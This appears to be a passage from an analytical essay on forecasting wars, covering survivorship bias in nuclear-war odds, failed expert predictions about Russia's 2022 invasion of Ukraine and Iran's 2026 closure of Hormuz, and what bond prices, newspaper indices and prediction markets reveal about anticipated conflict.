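Suppose the chance of an all-out nuclear war since 1945 was either 10 percent or 90 percent. The absence of a war would normally favour the lower figure by 9 to 1, because peace had a 90 percent chance if that figure is right and a 10 percent chance if the other is. But only people who are alive can look back and ask how likely a war was. If we weight each possible history by how many people would be alive to observe it, and a war would have left half as many people, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. If a war would have left one person in a hundred, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and the long peace is almost no evidence of how dangerous the period was.

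*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes this effect for asteroid impacts and other natural disasters, and calls the resulting error anthropic overconfidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes a way to estimate an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters without this bias. The method works only for dangers that do not depend on human activity, so it cannot be used for war.

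Philosophers disagree about whether to weight possible histories by their number of observers. Even if this weighting is correct, it makes a large difference only for wars that would kill nearly everyone. It makes almost no difference to Clauset's results, since the deadliest war in his data left well over 90% of the world's population alive.

Near misses partly get around the problem because they leave witnesses. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) says that one man, Vasili Arkhipov, may have stopped a Soviet nuclear attack during the Cuban missile crisis. Arkhipov, a naval officer, reportedly refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing. But the record of near misses is also selective, because governments keep them secret. Arkhipov's story became widely known only in 2002, so any list of near misses compiled in the first forty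 years after the crisis would probably have left it out.

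## Expert forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine and the closing of Hormuz

In the winter of 2021–22, many specialists predicted in print that Russia would not launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. In June 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that closing the Strait of Hormuz would be "economic suicide" for Iran. Iran closed it in March 2026. The original predictions and the reasons for them are on record, so readers don't have to rely on what the forecasters later remembered.

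### The experts' case against an invasion

Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, examined forecasts made between late 2021 and the invasion, concentrating on the most prominent. Most were in English, and some were by Russians. The experts were scholars of how wars start and what deters them, military analysts at think tanks, and specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe. Most of the material was short reports and media comments, because academic journals publish too slowly to follow a crisis that lasts a few months.

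These experts overwhelmingly thought a full-scale invasion unlikely. A great many of them, "possibly a vast majority", reasoned that it would harm Russia too much. Driedger and Polianskii cite eleven such forecasts but do not say how many they read, so their article gives no exact share. They admit they too had thought an invasion unlikely, for largely the same reason.

The forecasters emphasized different consequences of an invasion. Frederick Kagan and colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reviewed the risks Putin would face and judged him "very unlikely to launch an invasion". Victor Mironenko, the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research, said Ukraine would turn into "another Afghanistan". Alexandra Vacroux of Harvard stressed the damage that would follow if Western governments cut Russia off from SWIFT, the messaging network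 that banks use for international payments.

In many of the forecasts, experts also considered Putin's own position. They expected casualties, isolation and sanctions to turn Russians against their government, and thought a leader who wanted to stay in power would avoid that. These experts distinguished Russia's interests from Putin's, but thought he could not escape the consequences of a war.

### What they missed about Moscow

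Driedger and Polianskii argue that the experts paid too little attention to how much risk the Russian government had become willing to accept and to how badly it processed information. They do not think the experts were wrong to reason from costs and benefits.

A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a certain result worth the same on average. Such a leader is more likely to start a war, because doing so involves at least two gambles, on whether the other side will resist and on how bad the fighting will be. Driedger compared Russia's operations in Georgia in 2008, in Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014, and in the whole of Ukraine in 2022. He found that the Russian government had become steadily more willing to risk foreign retaliation, discontent at home and a long entanglement.

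The other fault, which Driedger and Polianskii call misplaced certainty, is believing that events are more predictable and less dangerous than they are. Suppose a government values a quick victory at 50, a long war at −50 and staying out at 0. If the chance of a quick victory is 45 percent, invading is worth −5 on average. Most governments would stay out, but one that likes to gamble might invade. Now suppose the true chance is 20 percent, which makes invading worth −30, but officials tell the president it is 80 percent. The president then expects invading to be worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30, and may invade even without liking to gamble.

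There is some evidence that Putin received bad advice of this kind. Russian officials who defected have described a culture of confirming what the leadership seemed to believe. Then CIA director William Burns and then director of national intelligence Avril Haines said that Putin doubted the West would react forcefully, because of high winter energy prices and political change in France and Germany. Russia also left large reserves in Western institutions, which froze them after the invasion. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov later said that no one could have predicted such sanctions. A government that expected them would have had a strong reason to move the money, though moving it might have revealed its plans.

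Putin seems to have reasoned about Europe much as the experts reasoned about him. Europe needed Russian gas, so it would not impose harsh sanctions that would also hurt Europe. He had some recent evidence for this. The sanctions imposed since 2014 had cost Russia an estimated 2.5 to 3 percent of its annual output, but they largely spared oil and gas. Only a year after Russia seized Crimea, its state gas company, Gazprom, and European partners agreed to build the Nord Stream 2 pipeline to Germany. German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline as Russian troops gathered in 2021.

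The experts had respectable reasons for overlooking all this. Well-supported research showed that Russia's elite lived off corruption, that the government put its own survival first, and that it usually tried to limit the risks of its military operations. Each finding suggested that the government would avoid a big war. Assassinations abroad and the hacking of the German parliament looked reckless, but they were harder to interpret, because the government may have correctly judged that it would get away with them.

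Driedger's finding about risk also came after the invasion, which is the highest point in his series. A forecaster in 2021 had only the earlier operations to go on. The consequences of those for Russia had been fairly mild, so a cautious government could have undertaken them as well as a bold one.

Driedger and Polianskii also mention other possible causes. Putin may have valued Ukraine more than outsiders realised, distrusted any Western promise about it, expected a surge of patriotism, or felt that Russia was steadily losing Ukraine. As they point out, a cost-benefit calculation can include all of these. But that makes the method less useful for prediction, because an analyst can conclude that Putin would invade or that he wouldn't by changing a value that nobody outside the Kremlin can observe.

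### Right about the damage, wrong about the decision

One of the eleven forecasters was Ivan Timofeev, the director general of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. Three weeks after the invasion he published an account of his mistake. Timofeev (2022), in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen*, returns to an article he had written on 25 November 2021, which listed seven likely consequences of an attack:

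- a long conflict
- Western help for Ukraine
- diplomatic isolation for Russia
- unprecedented sanctions
- great difficulty in controlling Ukrainian territory
- a Ukrainian society united against Russia
- division among Russians

He judged that all seven had come about in some form. "We made a mistake because we never made a mistake", he wrote. The analysts had assumed that anyone who understood the damage would decide against the war, and they had misjudged the attitudes of the people deciding.

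Timofeev says there were also clear reasons to expect an attack. Russia had used force several times since 2008 and had suffered little for it. It was increasingly unhappy with the Minsk agreements, which were supposed to settle the conflict in eastern Ukraine, and it feared that Western military bases would eventually appear on Ukrainian soil. Fears of this kind drive commitment problems. Timofeev still found an invasion improbable because he judged that the drawbacks far outweighed these reasons.

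Three weeks was too soon to judge the forecast. The long war, the Western weapons and the lasting hostility of Ukrainians turned out much as he had said, but the economic damage was smaller than most people expected in March 2022. Russian output fell by less than 2 percent that year and grew in the next two, and Putin was still in power in late 2026. The experts also misjudged the first weeks of fighting. According to Driedger and Polianskii, the experts whose forecasts they read did not think it likely that Ukraine could stop the advance on Kyiv. The experts foresaw a very costly war, but they were too confident about what it would do to Russia's economy and its ruler.

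To predict the consequences of a war, an expert needs to understand armies, economies and societies. Whether a government will start the war depends on what a few people believe and want. An expert who knows much more than the government about the likely consequences can predict its decision badly by assuming that the government knows them too.

### What the intelligence services had

The American and British governments had evidence about Russia's plans as well as its troops. In early December 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that, according to an American intelligence document, Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 soldiers. In January the British government said that Moscow was looking for someone to lead a pro-Russian government in Kyiv, and named a former Ukrainian member of parliament, who denied any involvement. On 18 February President Biden said he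 was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

French and German officials could see the same troops in satellite pictures, but most doubted that Russia would launch a full-scale attack. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, said in *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right, while the French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The outside experts had made the same argument. European officials also remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, and the Russian force looked too small to occupy a country of about 40 million people.

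In Kyiv, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western governments in late January 2022 not to spread panic. His public calm is weak evidence of what he believed, because he told *The Washington Post* that August that open warnings would have cost Ukraine 7 billion dollars a month. Ukrainian officials did not all agree. The head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, had warned in November 2021 of an attack in the first weeks of 2022.

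Evidence of secret plans was a better sign of an invasion than pictures of troops, because a government needs troops on the border both to attack and to bluff convincingly. Suppose the initial odds of an invasion were 1 to 9, and such a build-up is twice as common before an attack as before a bluff. Seeing the build-up raises the odds to 2 to 9, a chance of about 18 percent. Secret arrangements for governing the enemy's capital are of little use to a government that is bluffing. If they are ten times as common before an attack, learning of them as well raises the odds to 20 to 9, or about 69 percent. The ratio can't be enormous, because armies also write plans for wars they never fight, and the French and Germans had to take the Americans' word for much of the evidence.

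The agencies that predicted the invasion badly misjudged how it would go. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment on my part". Driedger and Polianskii write that senior security officials in the United States and Russia vastly overestimated Russian power relative to Ukraine's.

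The mistaken American estimate that Kyiv would fall in three days may even have made the American forecast of an invasion easier to believe. French officials expected a ruinous war, which made an invasion look foolish. Officials who expected a quick Russian victory could more easily see why Putin might try it. The American estimate was wrong about how the war would go, but it was probably closer than the French one to what Putin expected. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the evidence of Russia's plans would have been persuasive without it.

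### "Economic suicide" in the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is the narrow passage between Iran and Oman through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas used to travel. Iran closed the strait in March 2026, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Although the closure did not start a war, the argument that it would not happen has the same form as the argument that Russia would not invade Ukraine. In both cases, the reasoning was that the government would not act because it would lose more than it could gain.

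Iran had threatened many times to close the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026, first published in *The New York Times*), President Obama responded to threats in late 2011 with a secret message warning Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that interfering with the strait would bring a severe military response. Iran backed down. Dennis Ross, who worked on national security in Obama's White House, concluded that Iran would not risk its leadership's survival for the strait.

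In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. That month Rubio said that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" because Iran sold its own oil through it, and that the United States had options if Iran closed it anyway. Iran left the strait open, so a forecast based on costs was right again.

Eight months later, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, and President Trump called for the fall of Iran's government. Within days Iran was threatening tankers with boats, missiles and drones, and shipping through Hormuz almost stopped.

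*Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz*, a March 2026 CNN report by Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues, cited several sources who said that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Officials had believed that a closure would hurt Iran more than the United States, and Iran's empty threats the previous summer had strengthened that belief. The sources were anonymous, and officials often try to shift blame when a plan goes wrong. The White House said that it had prepared for anything Iran might do, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the story "patently ridiculous". But Rubio had publicly argued in 2025 that a closure would hurt Iran more, so at least one senior official held this view before the war.

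People who had taken part in American war games were much less surprised. For years officials had simulated conflicts with Iran at the Pentagon and elsewhere, and participants told *The New York Times* they had repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major attack by closing the strait. Ross said it was the first thing they looked at, "without exception". John Bolton, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the strait had been central to his discussions with Trump about overthrowing Iran's government, and he could not believe the closure had surprised Trump. They were all speaking after the event, so hindsight may have made the war games seem more unanimous than they were. But the danger was not secret. In mid-February 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard held a live-fire exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

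The players were forecasting what Iran would do after a major attack, while Rubio made his forecast during a limited one. Suppose that losing power is worth −100 to Iran's rulers and the economic harm from closing the strait is worth −15. Closing it is then worthwhile if it lowers their chance of losing power by more than 15 percentage points. After a limited strike, that chance might be only 5 percent, so closing the strait could not lower it enough, and might raise it by provoking a bigger attack. If the enemy has killed the supreme leader and the chance is 50 percent, closing the strait could easily be worthwhile. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had run some of the simulations, likewise said that the Iranians closed the strait because "we were going for regime change".

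Rubio's estimate of the cost was also wrong at first. Most analysts, including most of those who correctly expected a closure, had assumed that Iran would close the strait with dozens or hundreds of mines, which would have stopped its own tankers as well. Instead, Iran used few mines and relied on missiles and drones, which it could aim at other countries' ships. Tankers carrying Iranian oil kept passing through for weeks.

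### What the closure has cost Iran

The cost to Iran rose sharply once the United States responded. In mid-April, after peace talks failed, Trump imposed a naval blockade on Iran (Axios, *Iran war "halted" global economic momentum and fueled inflation, IMF warns*, 2026). Iran was loading about two million barrels of crude a day in March. By August it was loading 220,000 to 255,000, according to estimates in *How oil, gas losses have shrunk Iran’s GDP by 10 percent* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

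Iran's national output from late March to late June was 10.1 percent lower than a year earlier, according to official statistics office figures reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran economy contracts during US war* (2026). The oil and gas sector shrank by 26.4 percent and the rest of the economy by 4.6 percent. The currency lost more than half its value against the dollar in a year, and inflation averaged nearly 70 percent. For 2026 as a whole, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the economy to shrink by 7.6 percent, according to IranOilGas Network's *IMF projects 7.6% contraction in Iran’s economy in 2026*. The Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, expected it to shrink by 9 percent, according to Fitzgerald's December report, *Report casts doubt on US economic pressure forcing Iranian concessions* (2026).

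These figures combine the cost of closing the strait with damage from airstrikes and older sanctions, and inflation was already a problem before the war. The blockade did much of the harm to exports, but it counts as a cost of the closure only if Trump would not have imposed it otherwise.

Some of Iran's neighbours have lost more. *IMF Forecasts Bigger Contraction for Iraqi Economy* (Lee, 2026) cites an IMF forecast of double-digit contractions for Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar. The world economy has suffered much less. In October the IMF still expected it to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian-language station.

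The American planners therefore seem to have been right that a closure would hurt Iran more than the United States. But they could not predict what Iran would do from that comparison. Iran's rulers had to compare closing the strait with leaving it open while their enemies tried to overthrow them, and the American loss, though smaller, could still be large enough to give Iran something to bargain with.

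The closure has not been suicidal for Iran's government so far. It was still in power after nine months of war, and its central bank governor denied that the economy was collapsing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Amid US blockade, Iran central bank governor dismisses claims of economic crash*. But Hafezi (2026) reported in August, in *Battered by war, Iran’s rulers wary of more economic pain and unrest*, that Iran's leaders feared more hardship could set off new unrest. If the government eventually falls for economic reasons, Rubio will have been right about the consequence of closing the strait, but he will still have been wrong about whether Iran would close it.

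In June the two sides signed a memorandum under which the United States would lift its blockade and Iran would reopen the strait. Some ships returned, but in July the United States bombed Iran again after attacks on three commercial vessels (Al-Monitor, *US strikes Iran after Hormuz attacks, Tehran threatens response*, 2026). The agreement collapsed and the United States resumed its blockade. By mid-August traffic had nearly stopped, according to *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026).

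The war was still going on in early December 2026. *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what's next?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, counts 107 crossings of the strait in the last full week of November, about as many as in a single day before the war. The International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 150 incidents involving commercial ships, 35 of them in October, the worst month on record. American forces had struck Iran's Qeshm Island in early November, and Qatar was trying to restart talks, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026).

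Each government now appears to be making a similar forecast, that the other's costs will make it give way. Trump boasts of "the best blockade in naval history", while Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, says the strait will stay closed until the United States meets seven conditions. *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, cites American energy prices and Republican losses in the midterm elections as signs that the pressure is working.

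Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, did better in April by asking what Iran's government was trying to do. He wrote that it would probably endure the economic damage while raising costs for others and wearing down the political will of America's partners. The Institute of International Finance also doubts that the blockade will win strategic concessions, though it agrees the damage to Iran is substantial. One of Iran's conditions is a guarantee that the United States will stop its attacks before the strait reopens, so the two governments also have a commitment problem, which greater losses may not solve.

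### Whose estimate of the costs

In both cases the forecasters worked out what an action would cost and assumed that the government would decide as they would have done. The assumption broke down at different points:

| What the forecaster has to judge | Ukraine | Hormuz |
|---|---|---|
| What the action will cost | Mostly right, but too gloomy about Russia's economy | Wrong at first, because Iran kept exporting its own oil |
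| What the government thinks it will cost | Wrong, because Putin seems to have expected a short war and mild sanctions | Unclear |
| How much risk the government will accept | Too low | Too low once the government's survival was at stake |
| What the government faces if it does nothing | Perhaps too favourable, if Putin thought he was losing Ukraine | Wrong, because Iran's rulers were already under attack |

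More research into sanctions or urban warfare would have improved only the judgement in the top row. For the others, forecasters needed evidence about particular leaders, such as what their officials were telling them, what they had done with their money, and what they feared would happen if they waited. Some of this evidence was available, since anyone could see in March 2026 that the United States was trying to bring down Iran's government, but it was far harder to find out what Putin's advisers told him.

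A forecaster without such evidence can still ask what the government would have to believe for the action to make sense. Putin would have had to believe that Ukraine would fall quickly and that Europe would not impose severe sanctions. Both beliefs were wrong, but neither was bizarre, and American officials also expected a quick Russian victory. An analyst who considered this would have had good reason to raise the probability of war without changing any estimate of how much it would actually harm Russia.

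### Whether "unlikely" was a mistake

An expert who calls an invasion unlikely allows that it could happen. Experts also had reason to expect no war, since only about 19 percent of the crises since 1945 that began with a non-violent military move led to serious clashes or war. In the spring of 2021, Russia gathered about 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then withdrew some of them without attacking. Some people may have said then that Russia wouldn't invade because it had too much to lose. That forecast was correct, but few people remember it. The same is true of forecasts in 2011 and 2025 that Iran would leave the strait open.

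The invasion is still evidence about who judged the crisis better. If one analyst gave it a 10 percent chance and another gave it 60 percent, the second assigned six times the probability to what happened. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the second analyst's view of this crisis by 6 to 1. That is well short of proof, and it is only weak evidence of which analyst would do better in the next crisis.

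The Ukraine forecasts should also not count as many separate failures. If twenty experts say "10 percent" because they have all read the same research and assumed that Putin had too, their forecasts will succeed or fail together. For the same reason, the experts' agreement in January 2022 was weaker evidence for peace than it seemed.

Critics can test the reasons for a forecast even when one outcome cannot test its probability. The political analyst Harun Yilmaz wrote in 2022 that the Russian government had "a clear understanding of the risks on the ground" and had carefully analyzed the costs and benefits. That was a factual claim, and later evidence counts heavily against it. It would have been just as doubtful if Putin had called off the invasion. Similarly, the belief that Iran could not close the strait without giving up its own exports was false whether or not Iran tried.

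Other experts said what their forecasts depended on. The economist Sergei Guriev expected no invasion but noted that Putin might see benefits that outsiders did not know about. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, thought the likely reaction at home might deter Putin, if he understood it, "as one hopes he does". Vacroux warned that Russian leaders might have persuaded themselves that Ukrainians would abandon their government. Kagan and colleagues advised readers to look for solid evidence that Putin's thinking had changed before treating the apparent invasion plan as real. Readers could work out from these forecasts what news should change their minds, which they could not do from a flat assurance that Putin knew better than to invade.

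Driedger and Polianskii conclude that the guarded forecasts, which considered several causes and stated their assumptions, did better than the confident ones. This agrees with Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, but their own evidence is weak. They judged forecasts of a single event after they knew the result, and the forecasts they quote use phrases such as "very unlikely" instead of percentages. On Sherman Kent's scale, "probably not" meant about a 30 percent chance and "almost certainly not" about 7 percent. Once the invasion happened, a forecast of 7 percent was a much more serious miss than one of 30 percent, but nobody can tell which many of these experts meant.

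Public statements by officials were no more precise. Biden said he was "convinced" and Rubio spoke of "suicide", but neither gave odds, nor did the people who described the American war games. In early February 2022 American officials said that Russia had at least 70 percent of the forces it would need for a full-scale invasion, but that figure measured the build-up, not the chance of an attack. Forecasting platforms did publish probabilities for both wars.

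## Market prices and numerical forecasts of war

Market prices and published probabilities, like the written forecasts about Ukraine and Hormuz, record what people believed before the outcome, so hindsight cannot change them. Prices still need interpreting, because people buy and sell for many reasons besides fear of war.

### Government bonds in July 1914

A government bond pays a fixed sum each year. Its yield is that sum as a percentage of the bond's price, so the yield rises when investors will pay less for the bond. Fear of war should raise yields, because a government at war may borrow heavily, default, or repay its debts in money that has lost much of its value.

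Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, used figures from *The Economist* to follow the bonds of five great powers through the July Crisis. These were the yields, in percent:

| Bond | 26 June | 10 July | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British 2.5% consols | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| French 3% rentes | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| German 3% | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
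| Russian 5% | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austrian 4% | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

The assassination on 28 June had almost no effect on bond yields. Austrian yields jumped in the week to 17 July, several days before Vienna sent its ultimatum, so some investors were already worried about Austria. The other yields barely moved until the last week of July. The earliest English-language report Ferguson could find of possible financial damage from the crisis was on page 19 of *The Times* on 22 July.

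The Vienna stock exchange then closed on 27 July, the rest of the continent's exchanges had closed by 30 July, and London and New York closed on 31 July. London's stayed shut until January. The yields for 31 July understate the alarm because many people who wanted to sell could not. Scattered trades, some made in the street, suggest that by the end of the year Austrian bonds had lost 23 percent of their price, French bonds 13 percent, and British and Russian bonds about 9 percent each.

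In *Political risk and the international bond market*, Ferguson (2006) found that political events moved the London bond market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. The crises over Morocco and the Balkans hardly disturbed it. He thinks one reason is that gold production and bank lending had grown, leaving more money to invest. If so, the low yields of those years partly reflected plentiful money, not only confidence in peace.

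### Whether investors thought war impossible

Ferguson thinks investors knew that a great war was possible. English readers had been buying thrillers about German invasions for years. But in his view people could not attach a probability to such a war. He borrows this idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 gave the prospect of a European war as an example of something with no calculable probability. "We simply do not know," Keynes wrote. He thought that people in this position assume the present will continue and copy what everyone else is doing.

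The prices cannot settle whether investors had a low probability in mind or none. A bond's price reflects both the chance of war and the loss that investors expect if it comes:

$$\text{fall in price} \approx \text{rise in the chance of war} \times \text{expected loss in a war}$$

Between 17 and 24 July 1914 the yield on consols rose from 3.29 to 3.33 percent, which means their price fell by about 1.2 percent. If investors expected to lose 10 percent in a war, roughly what they had lost by the end of 1914, that fall implies they raised their estimate of the chance of war by 12 percentage points. But someone who held British government bonds until 1920 lost 46 percent after inflation. If investors had foreseen a loss that size, the same fall would imply a rise of less than 3 points. Consols had moved slightly more in one quiet week in June, so the July fall may have had nothing to do with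 war.

The yields are good evidence that few investors expected a ruinous war that summer. It is hard to tell from them whether investors thought the chance was 1 percent or 10 percent, especially as Ferguson says that financiers were more likely than soldiers to expect a short war.

He goes further and argues that the war cannot have been highly probable, since well-informed people with money at stake did not expect it, and that most traditional explanations of it are therefore "fatally flawed". But investors in London did not know what Germany had promised Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July, or that ministers in Vienna wanted demands Serbia would have to reject, so these secret decisions could have made war likely and the market would still have been surprised. The bond prices are stronger evidence against the story that Europe slid visibly towards war for ten years, because investors could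 see the same public crises as everyone else.

Investors' surprise at the outbreak of war in 1914 is itself open to dispute. *Canary in a Coal Mine* (Hanedar, Göktan and İnce, 2025) examines whether falling bond prices before 1914 were a sign that investors expected conflict, and suggests that some had begun to anticipate major wars.

### The different record of the 1930s

Investors in the 1930s remembered 1914. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. Polish bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1936, and Czech bonds from the spring of 1938. Ferguson interprets these movements as a sign of early pessimism about another world war, though he notes that many governments were defaulting or restricting payments abroad because of the Depression.

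On 1 October 1938, just after the Munich agreement, *The Economist* wrote that the City of London had been "caught utterly unprepared" in 1914, but that few people there had failed to see a strong possibility of war in recent weeks. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, however, did not believe in January 1939 that war was likely that year. Yet in the autumn of 1936 he had secretly told his officials to prepare a "war book", as a precaution against an emergency "never likely to happen". His public opinions alone would not reveal these preparations.

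Bond prices can also correct the opposite mistake, in which later writers make a war look more surprising than it was. According to the usual history of the Nordic countries, few people there saw the threat of war growing between 1938 and early 1940. Waldenström and Frey (2008), in *Did Nordic Countries Recognize the Gathering Storm of World War II?*, looked for sudden shifts in Nordic government bond yields and found that investors had seen the danger.

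Yields are harder to interpret when a government controls them. During the Second World War, as Fortune (2026) points out, the US Federal Reserve capped the rates on government debt and bought it in huge quantities, which kept American yields low. Yields can also rise for reasons other than fear of defeat or default. In the first three weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than 0.4 percentage points, largely because higher oil prices made investors expect inflation.

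### Bond prices before many wars

In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017), the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux extended the test to all wars within and between states from 1816 to 2007. He used government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought each war was. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk beforehand and to react with surprise as soon as the fighting began. Their record had not improved in 200 years. Wars that involved democracies produced larger shocks.

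Market prices can fall sharply when a war starts even if investors had judged the risk correctly. Suppose a bond is worth 100 in peace and 70 in war, and investors correctly put the chance of war at 20 percent. They will pay 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. If war comes, the price falls by 24, and if the crisis ends peacefully, it rises by 6. These changes cancel out over many crises, since 0.2 × 24 = 0.8 × 6. But a researcher who looks only at the wars will see a fall of 24 every time, and may conclude that investors always underestimate the risk.

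Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, argue against Chadefaux that nobody can tell from a fall in price whether investors were wrong without a full model of what they believed. They built such a model and applied it to 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020. Two weeks after a conflict involving the government began, the country's bonds had lost about 1.2 percent. Violence against civilians and fighting between private armed groups had no clear effect, which makes sense if investors care mainly about whether the government can repay them.

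In their model, investors who fully understood the news would have marked the bonds down much further at once. Real investors made only about 14 percent of that adjustment at first and had made about 75 percent after 15 days. Rexer and colleagues attribute most of the delay to poor information in the first days of fighting. Prices fell most in countries that had been peaceful for ten years, and did not fall at all in countries that had seen conflict in every one of those years. Investors also reacted less to conflicts that newspapers had covered heavily beforehand, presumably because the price already reflected the danger. The sample leaves out the poorest countries and contains no war between great powers, with which investors have much less experience.

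Chadefaux suggests that wars may also come as a surprise because governments act to prevent the ones everyone expects. Those wars are then less likely to happen, and the ones left to study are those that few people foresaw. This is a selection effect like the one Fearon described for threats.

A forecaster who uses bond prices also needs to know whose bonds to watch. In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) collected more than 300,000 monthly bond prices from over 90 countries since 1822. Military threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened states, but not of the states making the threats. An aggressor's bonds may therefore give no warning. Austria-Hungary was an exception in July 1914, when its own bonds fell as it prepared to threaten Serbia.

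### What newspapers showed

Newspapers also record what people thought before a war. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) used them to build a weekly index of tension for 167 countries from 1902 to 2011. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) explains that he searched an archive of 60 million newspaper pages for articles that mentioned a country together with a word such as "crisis", "clash" or "attack". The method is crude. For example, an article about Sir Edward Grey's attempt to avert a general conflict raises the score for France because it also mentions France. But even this kind of article carries some information, because diplomats rarely call conferences to prevent a war unless someone fears it.

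The number of such articles rose well before wars began. Using only information available at the time, Chadefaux could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85 percent confidence. The index improved predictions more than a year before wars between states and about six months before civil wars. *Saving Human Lives* adds that war was more likely when the amount of conflict news had fluctuated over the previous year, perhaps because negotiations kept failing and restarting.

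Even with these results, a warning from the index could be right far less than 85 percent of the time, because wars are rare. *Early Warning Signals for War in the News*, Chadefaux's earlier conference abstract on the study, reports that the method caught over 70 percent of large wars and gave false alarms in 16 percent of observations. If 100 of 10,000 observations came shortly before a war, the method would flag about 70 of them. If it also flagged 16 percent of the other 9,900, that would add 1,584 false alarms. Only 70 of 1,654 warnings, about 4 percent, would come before a war. A warning would still be useful, because it would raise the estimated risk from 1 percent to about 4 percent, but a government that acted on every warning would nearly always be acting on a false one.

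This also helps to reconcile newspaper coverage with bond prices. Reporters can write more and more about a danger while investors still correctly consider war unlikely, and the investors will then lose heavily in the minority of cases where war comes.

### Probabilities with a deadline

Forecasting platforms collect numerical probabilities from many people and combine them. Prediction markets let people trade a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 27 cents suggests a chance of about 27 percent. Both take much less guesswork to interpret than a bond price because they are about the event itself.

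According to Euromoney's *Markets can’t price this level of geopolitical risk*, most holders of shares and bonds ignored the Russian troops around Ukraine in February 2022, even after the American government warned on 10 February that an invasion was imminent. They assumed that diplomacy would succeed because that would have been economically rational. Many of the specialists reasoned the same way, so having money at stake did not protect investors from this mistake.

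Changes in a forecast can mislead if the question has a deadline. Suppose the chance of an attack is a steady 10 percent a month. The chance of an attack within three months is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If a month passes without an attack, the forecast for the same deadline should fall to 19 percent, and after another such month to 10 percent. A reader might think the danger was passing, though the monthly risk had not changed.

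The wording of the question matters just as much. Putin ordered troops into the separatist regions of eastern Ukraine on 21 February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion. Questions about Russian troops openly entering Ukraine and about an attack on Kyiv could have had different answers that week. Similarly, the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025 without starting a long war, so the chance of another American strike in early 2026 differed from the chance of the war that followed.

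A conditional forecast cannot be checked if its condition is never met. In the autumn of 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies put the chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew from the city that November without being surrounded, so nobody can say whether 50 percent was a good estimate. The estimate still had consequences. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports that the fear of nuclear use apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. It also quotes Antony Blinken, who was then leaving office as secretary of state, as saying that such fears had made the United States reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons because even a rise in the risk "from 5 to 15 per cent" was serious.

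### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(p_k - e_k)^2$$

As before, $p_k$ is the stated probability, and $e_k$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1.

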